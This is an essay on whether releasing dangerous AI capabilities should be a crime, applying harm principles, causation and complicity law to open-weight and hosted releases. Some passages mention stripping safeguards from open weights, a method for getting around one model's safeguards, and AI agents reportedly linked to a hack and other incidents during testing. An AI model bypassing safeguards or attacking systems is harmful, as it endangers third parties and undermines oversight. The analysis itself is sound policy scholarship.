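# Criminalising the release of dangerous AI capabilities, and cumulative harm from many actors

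## What would it mean to make releasing a dangerous AI capability a crime?

If releasing a dangerous AI capability were a crime, courts could convict and punish people for giving others access to an AI model that could substantially help them do grave harm. Most people who misused such a model would already be breaking criminal law, since poisoning, fraud and breaking into computers are crimes whatever tools the offender used. A release offence would cover whoever supplied the model, and it could apply before anyone was harmed.

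Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, argued that limits on what AI models can do and who may use them are justified when other measures are insufficient, the potential harm is high and there is a targeted way to intervene. Their examples include checks on users, filters on a model's outputs and controls on the resources needed to build it. They warned that such restrictions may cut legitimate use more than misuse. Legislators can impose all of these measures without involving a criminal court. Prosecuting the supplier is a much harsher step, and it is hard to justify because the supplier is usually not the one who does the harm, and where thousands of people supply or use slightly harmful tools, no single one of them may make much difference.

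### Dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI model that would substantially help someone cause grave harm, such as a biological attack or a major cyberattack. The ability to write insulting poems does not qualify because the harm is not grave, and the ability to repeat what a student could find in a textbook does not qualify because the help is not substantial.

Deciding which models count as dangerous is harder in practice. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets the public download its models, issued a policy in December 2026 of assessing each model's risks in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, harmful manipulation and loss of control (an AI system escaping human direction), according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026). The company classifies a model separately in each area rather than relying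 on an overall benchmark ranking, so the same model could count as dangerous for cyberattacks and harmless for chemistry. A criminal statute would need at least this much detail, because developers would not know which releases were illegal under a ban on "dangerous models" that named no field or threshold.

Many of these abilities are also useful. Software that finds flaws in a hospital's network can help the hospital's engineers as well as an intruder. Some abilities do no harm on their own. In Anderljung and Hazell's example, a model that designs new toxins becomes a problem only if somebody can produce and distribute them. "Substantial help" therefore usually means help with one part of a longer process, and experts can disagree about how large that part is.

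### Four acts called release

Release means making a model available to people outside the developer's control. The word covers at least four acts, which differ most in how far the developer can reverse them.

A developer may publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. A model has open weights when anybody can download, run and change them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes this from open source, which traditionally means that the code, data and methods are public too; many models that their developers call "open" come without the training data. Nobody can recall weights once they are published (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). For example, after the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released,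 people found that it could produce child sexual abuse material. The original was eventually withdrawn, but copies still circulate widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Users can also remove the safeguards in open weights, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes as relatively easy.

Private sharing is narrower than publication because the developer sends the weights only to a chosen recipient, such as a university laboratory or a corporate customer. The developer can ask for the file back, and can sue if the recipient breaks a contract, but has no sure way to check that every copy is gone. If one recipient posts the file online, private sharing becomes publication. If a hacker steals the weights, the developer has not made them available to anyone, although legislators may want a separate rule about careless security.

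When a developer offers access through a service, the weights stay on computers it controls and customers send their requests over the internet. The developer can filter answers, watch for abuse, close accounts and shut down the service. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer in the world (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A developer could not do this if the weights were already on other people's computers. Even with a service, though, customers keep any text or code the model gave them before the shutdown.

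The remaining act is publishing a modified version of a model that someone else built. A person downloads the model's weights, changes them and puts the result online, often on Hugging Face, a website that hosted more than 200,000 text-generating models by mid-2025. They may have made the model more dangerous on purpose or without noticing. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it. The original developer cannot withdraw the new version, and the original licence may be of little use. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly prohibited.

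The provider of a hosted model can partly undo its release, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot. An official who finds a hosted model too dangerous can order it offline. Once weights are published, an order comes too late to contain them, so the law has to influence the developer's decision beforehand, either by requiring permission or by threatening a penalty. DeepSeek's own rules reflect this difference by evaluating downloads and hosted services separately. The company tests candidates for open release without the protections that a service would add, because downstream users could run the model that way. TechNode reports that the company will not publish the weights of models in its highest risk tier without documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin.

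### What makes a rule criminal

Legislators can discourage an act without making it a crime. They can let a regulator fine those who do it, require a licence for it, or make whoever causes harm pay damages to the victims. Making the act a crime differs from all of these, but the financial penalty is not always larger. A regulator may fine a large company hundreds of millions of dollars, while a criminal court may let a first offender off with a small payment.

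A conviction differs from other penalties mainly because a court declares publicly, in the name of the community, that the defendant did wrong. A company can treat a regulator's fine as a cost of doing business, and people may think no worse of it, but paying a criminal fine does not remove the condemnation. A conviction also brings punishment, which for a person can mean prison. Courts in many countries can convict a company, but they can only fine it, restrict it or dissolve it. The criminal record outlasts the sentence, and many years later a software engineer can still lose or be refused a job, a professional licence or a visa because of it.

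Because so much is at stake, the prosecutor must meet a high standard of proof. In common-law countries such as the United States and England, this is proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas someone claiming damages generally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. If the evidence makes it about 70 per cent likely that an attacker used one company's model rather than a rival's, a victim suing that company could win on this point. Courts put no exact figure on reasonable doubt, but a prosecutor who had to prove the same point should lose.

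A licence rule can work much faster than a criminal prosecution, as events in 2026 showed. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the Commerce Department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the company complied at once. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the technique had turned up only a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and outsiders could not check the government's side. But the dispute did not have to be settled before the order took effect. In a criminal trial, the government would have had to produce its evidence and let the defence challenge it before any punishment.

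Lawsuits fall somewhere in between. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging that poor safeguards and oversight during testing had endangered the public and contributed to the July hack of Hugging Face and at least 80 other incidents involving OpenAI's agents (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*). A state may also combine methods, for instance by making it a crime to publish certain model weights without a licence. The prosecutor would then have to prove that the developer had no licence, but might not have to prove that the model was dangerous.

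### The parts of an offence

Criminal lawyers divide an offence into as many as four parts, and the prosecutor has to prove each part that the statute contains:

1. Conduct is what the defendant did, or failed to do despite a duty to act.
2. Circumstances are facts that must have been true at the time.
3. A result is something that the conduct must have brought about.
4. Fault is the defendant's state of mind or lack of care. It may be intent, knowledge, recklessness (knowingly taking an unreasonable risk) or negligence (missing a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed).

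In the crime of receiving stolen goods, the conduct is receiving the goods, the circumstance is that they were stolen, and the fault is typically knowing or believing that they were stolen. The prosecution doesn't have to prove any result, so the crime is complete even if the owner gets everything back. Murder, by contrast, requires proof that the defendant caused a death.

A legislature could draft a release offence in two ways. It could forbid publishing the weights of a model while knowing that the model has a dangerous capability. Publishing is then the conduct, the capability is a circumstance, and the crime is complete on upload, whether or not anyone misuses the model. It could instead forbid recklessly publishing such weights and thereby causing death. A developer who did the same thing in the same state of mind would then commit the offence only if an attack killed someone and a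 court accepted that the publication caused the death. This narrower offence spares developers whose models never hurt anyone, but prosecutors cannot use it until someone has died, by which time the weights will have been widely copied.

### Two invented cases

In the single-release case, a developer, D, publishes the weights of a model with a dangerous capability for cyberattacks. D has built in safeguards and attached a licence that forbids harmful use. A curious user, U, modifies the model so that it answers requests it used to refuse, and publishes the new version. An attacker, A, downloads U's version and uses it to disable a hospital chain's computers, and patients die. D has never heard of U or A. Only A wanted to hurt anyone, but A could not have used this model if D had kept the weights private. The case can vary in what D's tests had shown before publication, how much U understood,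 and whether A could have managed the attack with another model.

In the many-actors case, thousands of people each release or use a slightly harmful tool. Suppose the tool writes persuasive fraudulent emails, each addressed to a particular victim. The expense need not deter anyone. Anderljung and Hazell noted in 2023 that one commercial language model service charged $0.002 for 750 words. Most of these people cause small losses or none, but together they empty many savings accounts, and the public stops trusting genuine messages from banks.

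An individual's act can make little difference here because it is minor or because it is replaceable. If each person runs a separate small fraud, each act is minor, and stopping one person reduces the total harm only slightly. If thousands of people post copies of the same tool and any one copy would supply every fraudster, each act is replaceable. Deleting one copy then prevents no harm, although deleting all of them would prevent a great deal. In the single-release case, D's act may have made an enormous difference, but it led to deaths only through another person's decision. A fraudster in the many-actors case, by contrast, may intend all the harm he does and still add almost nothing to the total.

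Legislators are considering criminal penalties of this kind. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, introduced in the US Congress in September 2026 and now in committee, proposes prison terms of up to 20 years. It would cover distributing the systems it bans as well as developing them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Senators from both parties have also pressed for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, as Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* describes a draft ban in China on exporting AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and notes that Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the weights.

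## What do the two harm principles say?

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill wrote that "the only purpose" for which society may rightfully use power over an adult against his will "is to prevent harm to others". Lawyers and philosophers call this the harm principle and often start from it when they ask what the state may punish. A government that followed Mill could not imprison a developer merely because its model wrote blasphemous poems. But his sentence does not settle whether a release must itself be harmful to be made a crime, or whether it is enough that banning releases would prevent harm.

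Mill seems to have given both answers. In the same paragraph he added that the conduct society wants to deter must be likely to produce evil to someone else. This is a condition on the conduct, whereas his famous sentence concerns the purpose of interfering with it. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, found later writers sliding between these ideas in the same way. Joel Feinberg, the American philosopher whose *Harm to Others* (1984) is the classic modern treatment, officially defined the principle by what a criminal law would prevent, and then wrote mainly about which conduct is harmful. Duff and Marshall therefore distinguish two principles:

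- Under the Harm Prevention Principle, there is good reason to criminalise a type of conduct if doing so will efficiently prevent harm to others.
- Under the Harmful Conduct Principle, there is good reason to criminalise a type of conduct if that conduct is itself harmful to others.

Scholars still dispute which of these Mill held. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, a reply to a 2024 article by Mark Tunick, notes that Mill would have let the state compel people to testify in court, even though a witness who stays silent would not ordinarily count as causing the harm that follows. In an 1868 letter, Mill wanted the law to pursue receivers of stolen goods more vigorously, because without them nobody could make a living from theft. A receiver takes nothing from the owner but makes other people's thefts worthwhile, much as a developer who publishes a dangerous model may make other people's attacks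 possible. This evidence doesn't settle the dispute, because Mill may have thought the state could interfere with anyone whose conduct is part of the chain of events leading to harm.

The two principles usually agree, because a law that reduces harmful conduct also prevents harm. But they disagree in some cases, and *Harm Principles* (Edwards, 2015) gives an example from English law. The crime of battery covers any unwanted touching that goes beyond what people ordinarily expect, and much of it hurts nobody. If Parliament legalised the harmless kind, more people would probably touch strangers in ways they believed harmless, and some would misjudge it or start a fight. Criminalising every battery may therefore prevent harm even though many batteries do none. Conversely, a ban on harmful conduct may prevent no harm if it leaves the conduct to less scrupulous people who make it worse.

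Each principle supplies only a good reason to criminalise, which falls well short of a full justification. A ban on publishing certain model weights might prevent an attack and still be a mistake if it stopped too much useful research, cost too much to enforce or worked no better than a licence. Duff and Marshall add that police officers, prosecutors and judges also decide what to treat as criminal. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, a court must dismiss a case if the defendant's conduct did not cause or threaten the harm the offence exists to prevent. A judge applying such a rule might let off a developer whose release fell under the statute but endangered nobody.

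### Harm and wrong

In an earlier text, Feinberg distinguished the ordinary sense of harm, in which an earthquake can do harm, from the usual legal sense, in which only people can invade someone's interests. A person's interests are the things he has a stake in, such as his health, savings or home. *Harm to Others* narrowed the idea further, counting a setback to someone's interests as harm only if it also wrongs him. A company that gives away a good translation model may ruin a rival that sells one, but it does not wrong the rival by competing fairly. An attacker who disables a hospital's computers does harm in this narrower sense, because he sets back the patients' interests and wrongs them.

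Feinberg's definition is awkward to apply to D, the developer in the single-release case. The patients' deaths are setbacks, and A wronged the patients by attacking the hospital, but the two sides dispute whether D wronged them as well. Tahzib, in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle*, discusses a challenge of this kind from the philosopher Joseph Raz: if we must know what rights people have before we can say who harmed whom, we cannot use harm to work out their rights. If "harm" already means a wrongful setback, a prosecutor who says that D acted wrongly because D did harm is arguing in a circle. Edwards prefers to keep the ideas apart, and thinks legislators can require both harm and wrongdoing without defining "harm" to include wrongdoing.

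Even then they must decide what to compare the victim's position with. Edwards imagines a doctor who maliciously gives a patient a drug that prolongs her fever. If the doctor had done nothing, a colleague would have poisoned her. The drug leaves her worse off than she was entitled to be, but no worse off than she was a moment earlier or would have been without it. Suppose a rival would have published an equally dangerous model a week after D did. D could say that the patients would have died anyway, but their families could reply that the patients were entitled not to have either company expose them to the attack.

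The wrongfulness constraint requires that only wrongful conduct be made criminal, because a conviction condemns the person convicted. Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch, in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), argued that a state that convicts someone who has done no wrong publicly defames him. Duff, in *Towards a Modest Legal Moralism*, treats the constraint as a matter of truthfulness, because if the law presents crimes as wrongs, they should actually be wrongs.

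This constraint fits easily with the Harmful Conduct Principle. Harming people is usually wrong, and so is exposing them to unreasonable danger, which is why Duff and Marshall revise the principle to cover conduct that wrongfully causes harm or creates a danger of it. The constraint is harder to reconcile with the Harm Prevention Principle, since an act is not wrong just because banning it would do some good.

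Duff and Marshall's solution is to justify a regulation before justifying a crime. Regulating something need not involve condemning anyone, so legislators can begin with a rule that is simply useful, such as a ban on publishing the weights of certain models without a licence. If the rule is well designed to prevent serious harm and its burdens are reasonable, citizens have a duty to obey it. Breaking it is then a rule-based wrong, or malum prohibitum, and there is good reason to make the breach a crime. Parliament can pass the rule and the penalty in one statute, provided that the case for the rule does not depend on the penalty.

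The philosopher Victor Tadros offers a counter-example. Suppose that many people carry knives only to defend themselves against others who carry them. A regulation alone would not change enough people's habits, so carrying a knife would remain reasonable. If the state made it a crime, far fewer people would do it, and the excuse of self-defence would disappear. Carrying a knife would then be wrong only because it was a crime. Duff replies that once a justified regulation exists, carrying a knife without needing it for protection is already wrong, and anyone who does need it should have a defence in court. I see no reason to reject this reply, but it works only if the statute contains the defence. Criminals might already have models that can attack hospital networks, and a security company might publish a similar one so that hospitals can test themselves. The company would need the same kind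 of defence.

A licence rule will also cover some developers who could have published safely without a licence. Duff and Marshall discuss the same complaint from expert drivers who know they can exceed the speed limit without endangering anyone. Parliament cannot simply add "unless you can do so safely", because overconfident drivers would think it applied to them. It could let experts take a special test, but experts who skipped it would still break the law by speeding safely. The expert must obey so that the state can control other drivers, which is fair if the burden on her is small. A developer could hardly object to filing its test results a fortnight before publication, but it would have a much stronger complaint if the state forbade it to publish any weights.

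### Limits on the law and reasons for it

Writers also disagree about how far a harm principle should limit or justify criminalisation. Edwards calls a principle a constraint if legislators may never criminalise conduct without satisfying it, and permissive if they may sometimes criminalise conduct on other grounds. He calls it positive if satisfying it gives them a reason to criminalise, and negative if satisfying it only removes an objection. He classifies the best-known versions as follows.

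| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Simester and von Hirsch: preventing harm is a reason to prohibit conduct, and a prohibition that prevents none is impermissible | Mill: society may use power only in order to prevent harm, but having that aim is not itself a reason to use it |
| Permissive | Feinberg: preventing harm is a reason to prohibit conduct, but preventing serious offence can be one too | None of these writers |

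Edwards reads Mill's principle as negative, because people cannot create a reason for a law just by having a good purpose. Duff and Marshall's two principles are both positive and allow other grounds for criminalising conduct.

The principles also differ in whether legislators have to examine the law's effects, the conduct or their own aims. Mill was concerned with aims. Feinberg's official principle concerns effects. So does Simester and von Hirsch's, although they sometimes write as if the test were whether the conduct hurts anyone. By Duff and Marshall's count, Edwards arrived at 24 possible harm principles by combining distinctions like these.

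Tadros (2011) examined two constraints, one against criminalising harmless conduct and another against criminalising conduct when doing so prevents no harm. He concluded that neither is valid as it stands. In his view, each captures part of the truth, but legislators must also consider sovereignty, roughly a person's authority over her own body and affairs. Tomlin (2014), in *Retributivists! The Harm Principle Is Not for You!*, distinguished four versions of the harm principle. One is Mill's. The other three would limit the criminal law, respectively, to conduct that is wrong because it is harmful or risky, to conduct that is harmful or risky whether or not that makes it wrong, and to cases in which criminalising the conduct prevents harm.

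Tomlin argued that retributivists should reject all four. A retributivist thinks that the state may sometimes punish wrongdoers because they deserve it, even if this prevents no harm. Someone with this view could support punishing a reckless developer while accepting that it would prevent no attacks. Tomlin's claim is that people cannot comfortably combine retributivism with any of the four, and he does not claim to be a committed retributivist himself.

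### Two arguments for a harm principle

Edwards sketches two arguments for having a harm principle at all, without defending either in full.

According to the grievance argument, the state may impose and enforce a duty only if breaking it would give another person a grievance, and people have a grievance only if the conduct harms them or puts them at risk. If this is right, the state may punish only harmful or risky conduct. The hospital patients might well have a grievance against D if D's own tests had shown what the model could do. It is harder to find anyone with a grievance against a researcher who publishes a safe model without the required licence. Duff and Marshall would say that she wrongs her fellow citizens, who have accepted the burden of the rule, but that is a different complaint from being put in danger.

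The clumsiness argument starts with the damage criminal law does. Prison is meant to make prisoners' lives worse, but it often also harms them in ways no judge ordered, through abuse, trauma or addiction. Families and employers suffer too. A suspect may lose his career even if a jury acquits him. Even before anyone commits a crime, people avoid lawful activities that look too much like the forbidden one. A university might withhold a harmless model because its lawyers could not rule out a prosecution. Officials cannot control where all this harm falls, and some of it is bound to fall on people who do not deserve it. Edwards argues that only preventing other harm can justify using criminal law.

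The grievance argument supports a principle based on the harmfulness of the conduct, while the clumsiness argument supports one based on the results of the law. A retributivist could accept everything Edwards says about the damage and still reject his conclusion, because she thinks giving wrongdoers what they deserve can also be worth some damage.

### Four objections and Edwards's replies

Edwards defends the version of the harm principle that allows legislators to criminalise conduct only if doing so would probably prevent harm. He considers four objections to it.

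The philosopher Arthur Ripstein imagined a stranger who slips into someone's house, naps in the bed and leaves without the owner ever finding out. The stranger has wronged the owner but harmed nobody, so a harm principle seems to forbid punishing him, which makes it too narrow. In reply, Edwards compares a country that bans all trespass with one that bans only harmful trespass. In the second country, more people would enter other people's houses, sometimes while the owner was home. Some owners would buy locks with money they could have spent on something better. Banning harmless trespass would probably prevent these harms, so his version of the harm principle allows the ban.

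Critics object that this is the wrong reason for the ban. They say that trespass is a crime because of what the intruder does to the owner, and that it would be grotesque to explain the crime of rape by its effects on third parties. Edwards answers that his principle does not explain why anything is wrong. Legislators may ban trespass because it wrongs the owner, as long as the ban would probably also prevent harm.

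Another worry is that the state uses people as mere means if it punishes one person to prevent harm by another. Edwards borrows an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. A traveller uses a ticket-seller to get a ticket, but does not treat the seller as a mere means if the traveller also respects him as a person with projects of his own. Legislators can show similar respect by punishing only people who have acted wrongly and deserve it. This reply is convincing when the defendant knowingly put others in danger, but less so for a careful developer whose only wrong was to break a rule designed mainly to control careless ones, because the reply then depends on whether the rule was too demanding of her.

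The last objection is that Edwards's version would allow too many laws, such as a ban on picking daisies, which would prevent a few bad backs and allergic reactions. Edwards could reply that picking daisies isn't wrong, but then only the wrongfulness constraint would rule out the ban. *What is the Harm Principle For?* makes this criticism of Simester and von Hirsch, arguing that their account would lose little of significance without its harm principle. Edwards instead adds two conditions. Legislators must have no morally better way to prevent the harm, all things considered, and the harm the law does must not be disproportionate to the harm it prevents.

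A release ban that prevented slightly more harm than it caused might still be disproportionate. Officials would be inflicting the harm of punishment themselves, partly on purpose, whereas without the ban they would only be failing to prevent the attacks. Some philosophers reject this distinction, or deny that it applies to governments. But the two conditions do answer the daisy example. They also let the harm principle rule out a useless law against publishing a dangerous model, which the wrongfulness constraint cannot do if publishing the model is plainly wrong.

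### The principles applied to release

Whether a release is harmful and whether a ban would prevent harm are separate questions, so there are four combinations of answers. In the table, a release counts as harmful if it wrongfully causes harm or creates a danger of it.

| | A ban would efficiently prevent harm | A ban would not efficiently prevent harm |
|---|---|---|
| The release is harmful | Both principles give a reason to criminalise | Only the Harmful Conduct Principle gives a reason |
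| The release is harmless | Only the Harm Prevention Principle gives a reason | Neither principle gives a reason |

The principles agree in two of these cases. Suppose D's tests showed that the model could disable hospital networks, no similar model was available, and the threat of prison would have deterred D from publishing. If D's release wrongfully endangered patients, even though A later chose to attack, both principles support a ban. Neither supports banning a spell-checker if the ban would make nobody safer.

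The two principles differ on whether there is a reason to criminalise harmful releases that a ban cannot stop. Suppose everyone willing to publish such models lives abroad or posts anonymously, and none of them fears prosecution. Under the Harmful Conduct Principle there is still a reason to criminalise what they do, because a community may want to condemn people who recklessly endanger others even if it seldom catches them. The Harm Prevention Principle gives no such reason, and on Edwards's version the ban would be impermissible because it would do some harm and prevent none. The ban might also make matters worse if careful developers obeyed it and only careless ones kept releasing models.

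The remaining case is a harmless release that breaks an effective rule. Suppose that a licence system prevents attacks because developers are not allowed to judge for themselves whether their models are safe. A researcher publishes a model without a licence, knowing from thorough tests that it is harmless. The Harmful Conduct Principle gives no reason to punish her, but the Harm Prevention Principle does, because the rule prevents harm and would stop working if it exempted everyone who felt sure of their own tests. But her wrong is ignoring the licence requirement, and a court should not sentence her as though she had put lives at risk. Duff and Marshall make the same point about drunk-driving limits, arguing that a court sentencing a driver for being over the limit should not assume that he was unfit to drive unless the prosecution has proved it. A legislature that wanted long prison terms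 for dangerous releases would therefore need a separate offence, or a more serious form of this one, in which the prosecutor had to prove the danger.

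## Is release harmful when someone else does the harm?

D, the developer in the single-release case, can argue that A chose to attack the hospitals, while D only published a model that many other people used for honest work. If A alone did the harm, D's release was not harmful, and the Harmful Conduct Principle gives no reason to criminalise it.

### The attacker's free choice

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account of this idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They imagined someone who throws a lighted cigarette into dry bracken. If an ordinary breeze spreads the flames to a forest, he has caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to die when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger has caused it. They argued that a free, deliberate and informed act intended to bring about the harm usually breaks the causal link with whatever came before. Lawyers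 call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act, and A's attack fits the description well.

Without some such rule, a map publisher might be held responsible for a burglar's choice of route. Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch defend the same idea as a right. In *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*, her review of their book, Ferzan (2013) reports that they think a liberal state must treat people as separate individuals, each responsible for the consequences of their own actions.

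But D may have wronged the patients even if only A caused their deaths. In 1948 an English court made a decorator pay for jewellery a thief had stolen, because the decorator had gone out and left his client's front door unlocked. The thief acted freely, but guarding against thieves was part of the decorator's duty. Ferzan quotes the philosopher Michael Moore, who similarly says that nobody has a moral privilege to send a jogger across Central Park at night to buy cigarettes. She also cites the legal theorist Andrew Cornford, who asks why people should have to watch for other dangerous events but not for other people's actions.

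A Californian case makes his question harder to avoid. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for criminal lawyers, describes how Marjorie Knoller walked two powerful, unmuzzled dogs through her apartment building after about 30 incidents in which they had been out of control or had threatened people and other dogs. The dogs killed a neighbour, and a jury convicted Knoller of involuntary manslaughter, among other crimes. Unlike D, she could not argue that a human attacker had freely chosen to do the harm. But if D knew as much about the danger from attackers as Knoller knew about her dogs, it is not clear why D should be free to ignore that danger because the attackers are human.

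One answer is that the state can threaten attackers, but not dogs, with prison. That is a good reason to blame A more than D, but not to let D disregard A, especially if A lives in a country that will never extradite him.

### When a supplier should answer for the harm

The patients' deaths are a remote harm, meaning one that follows from an act only through later choices, usually by other people. In *Extending the Harm Principle* (1996), von Hirsch asked when it is fair to count such a harm against the person who acted first. Duff and Marshall illustrate the problem with a man who leaves a gun and ammunition in his car. A thief might break in, take the gun and shoot someone. The owner has made the shooting possible and could have foreseen it, but he did not want it and took no part in it.

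Feinberg treated responsibility for harm done by others mainly as a matter of fault. He thought the state might punish the maker of a violent film that led viewers to commit violence, if the maker intended the violence or was reckless or negligent about it. Simester and von Hirsch require more than fault. They hold a person answerable for someone else's later crime only if he has some "normative involvement" in it, which goes beyond having made it more likely. According to Ferzan, advocating the crime or giving advice on how to commit it counts as involvement, but doing something that others happen to imitate does not.

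For Simester and von Hirsch, supplying an object can also involve the supplier in a crime committed with it, depending on what they call the object's core function. A car dealer is not involved in a customer's bank robbery, because cars have legitimate uses. A military flamethrower has no such uses, so anyone who supplies one is taking a position on what people will do with it. In borderline cases, they would have the legislature require proof that the supplier intended the criminal use.

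The reason for some limit is clearest when the accused has supplied nothing. *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms* discusses laws against passive begging, whose supporters argue that beggars signal to criminals that nobody is policing an area, so banning begging will reduce robbery. The article objects to punishing people merely for influencing other people's criminal choices, and uses accomplice law to work out where the limit should be. D did more than a beggar does, because A used D's model to carry out the attack.

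Under the core function test, D would probably escape liability, because a model that can write letters, translate contracts and find flaws in software is more like a car than a flamethrower. A developer who trained a small model only to break into hospital networks would be in a worse position, although even that model might help the hospitals' own engineers. U's version is a borderline case because it differs from D's mainly in answering requests that D's model refused, and some of the people who want those answers are security researchers.

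The test works badly for general-purpose models, because adding harmless abilities makes a product look more legitimate without making it any safer. A model that could help someone commit a massacre would easily pass if it were also widely used for accounting. Ferzan objects more broadly. She accepts that advocating a crime or supplying a flamethrower may be enough to make someone answerable, but sees no reason to think that nothing else could be. She asks why someone should escape responsibility if he knowingly leaves out a weapon for others to find and has no good reason for doing so. She would instead ask whether he imposed an unjustified risk, but admits that this only moves the problem.

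### Why D is not an accomplice

The law already punishes many people who help criminals. Under the rules on complicity, a court can convict someone of a crime they helped another person commit, so a lookout can be guilty of burglary without entering the house. A could not have attacked the hospitals in this way without D's model, but D's state of mind is the obstacle to convicting D.

American law on aiding and abetting generally requires that the helper wanted the crime to succeed. Knowing about the crime and not caring is usually not enough, according to Just Security, which compares two prosecutions. In 2014 the Department of Justice charged FedEx with distributing illegal drugs, alleging that it kept shipping parcels for online pharmacies after officials repeatedly warned it that the pharmacies' business was unlawful. Prosecutors dropped the case four days into the trial, without giving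 a reason. In the other case, two officers of Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for prostitution, pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three more. Backpage's staff had removed explicit offers of sex for money from the advertisements before publishing them, and had coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderators. The charge required a kind of intent similar to that for complicity, though it was not technically a complicity charge.

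FedEx gave the pharmacies the same service as everyone else, whereas Backpage tailored its help to people breaking the law. The prosecution's case against D is even weaker than the one against FedEx, because nobody had told D about A or any planned attack. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), a civil case about terrorism, the Supreme Court similarly held that providing a generic service that criminals later misuse is not aiding and abetting unless the provider consciously and culpably took part in the wrong.

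Ferzan doubts that purpose should matter so much. She asks why a prisoner who hands another inmate a home-made knife, knowing that the inmate means to stab a guard, should go free because he himself did not want the stabbing. In the case she cites, *United States v. Fountain* (1985), the appeal court upheld the supplier's conviction, reasoning that knowledge is enough for a crime as grave as murder. But even a court that followed *Fountain* would have to acquit D, who, like U, knew only that someone might misuse the model.

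Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, distinguishes malicious interactions with AI systems, where someone designs or uses the system to cause harm, from dangerous ones, which are lawful but can cause unintended harm. A company that deliberately offers a service for making sexual images of people without their consent might be its users' accomplice. D's release is of the dangerous kind, where Panattoni sees a risk that fear of new technology will lead legislators to punish too much.

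A prosecutor could also ignore A's guilt and charge D with a separate crime, such as reckless homicide. Indiana prosecutors tried this against Ford after three people died when the fuel tank of a Ford Pinto caught fire. They alleged that executives knew about the flaw and left it alone to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. Prosecuting D would involve a further difficulty, because homicide requires proof that the defendant caused a death, and D's lawyers would argue that A caused it. An offence of creating or taking an unreasonable risk would avoid this difficulty.

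### How much risk is too much

In *Harm to Others*, Feinberg proposed that the graver a possible harm is, the less likely it needs to be before the state may prohibit the conduct, and that the more valuable the conduct is, the more risk it is reasonable to take. Simester and von Hirsch describe a similar procedure, which they call the Standard Harms Analysis. In Ferzan's account of it, legislators weigh the gravity and likelihood of the harm against the social value of the conduct and the liberty people would lose under a ban. They then check that the ban would not infringe rights such as privacy or free expression.

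Suppose that publishing a model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people, which amounts to 10 expected deaths. Almost all such releases would lead to no deaths, but if a great many developers independently took the same risk, there would be about 10 deaths per release on average. Suppose also that hospitals would save 4 lives by using the model to repair their systems. The expected deaths would then exceed the lives saved. If the release saved 20 lives instead, it would be worth the risk, provided that lives were all that mattered.

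By the same arithmetic, a graver harm can outweigh the benefit of release at a lower probability. If release saves 4 lives, an attack that would kill 10,000 people outweighs that benefit if its probability is above 1 in 2,500, while an attack that would kill 100 would have to be more likely than 1 in 25.

Feinberg's rule does not specify what weights legislators should use, and Simester and von Hirsch make the same complaint about the Standard Harms Analysis. Many of a model's benefits, such as cheaper software or faster research, are hard to compare with deaths. Legislators might also think that 10,000 deaths at once are worse than 10 deaths in each of 1,000 towns, since a disaster can overwhelm the services that would normally help. And it may matter that the patients did not agree to the risk.

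The answer also depends heavily on the estimated probability of an attack. If the chance in the first example were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of deaths would be only 1, and saving 4 lives would justify the release. An expert might easily be wrong by a factor of ten about a kind of attack that has never happened.

Whether D took an unreasonable risk depends on what D knew or should have known when releasing the model. A release can therefore be reckless even if no attacker ever finds the model, but a use that nobody could have predicted does not make a careful release wrong.

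### Real danger and usual danger

Endangerment offences are either concrete or abstract. For a concrete offence, the prosecution must prove that the defendant's conduct created a real danger on the occasion charged. The prosecution does not have to prove this for an abstract offence, because the law forbids that type of conduct for being usually dangerous.

Duff and Marshall describe a motorist who drives round a blind corner on the wrong side of the road. If another car is coming, he endangers the people in it even if he just misses them. If the road is empty, he endangers nobody but has still driven dangerously, because he could not have known it was empty. German law treats drunk driving similarly. Driving while too drunk to drive safely carries up to one year in prison, or up to five years if it endangers another person's life or limb or valuable property.

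A developer, D, who publishes the weights of a dangerous model is like the motorist at the blind corner. D could not know who would download the model. If A had never existed, D would have endangered nobody in particular but would have taken the same risk with people's lives. The Harmful Conduct Principle can support an offence that covers both situations, provided people have a duty to consider how others may misuse what they publish.

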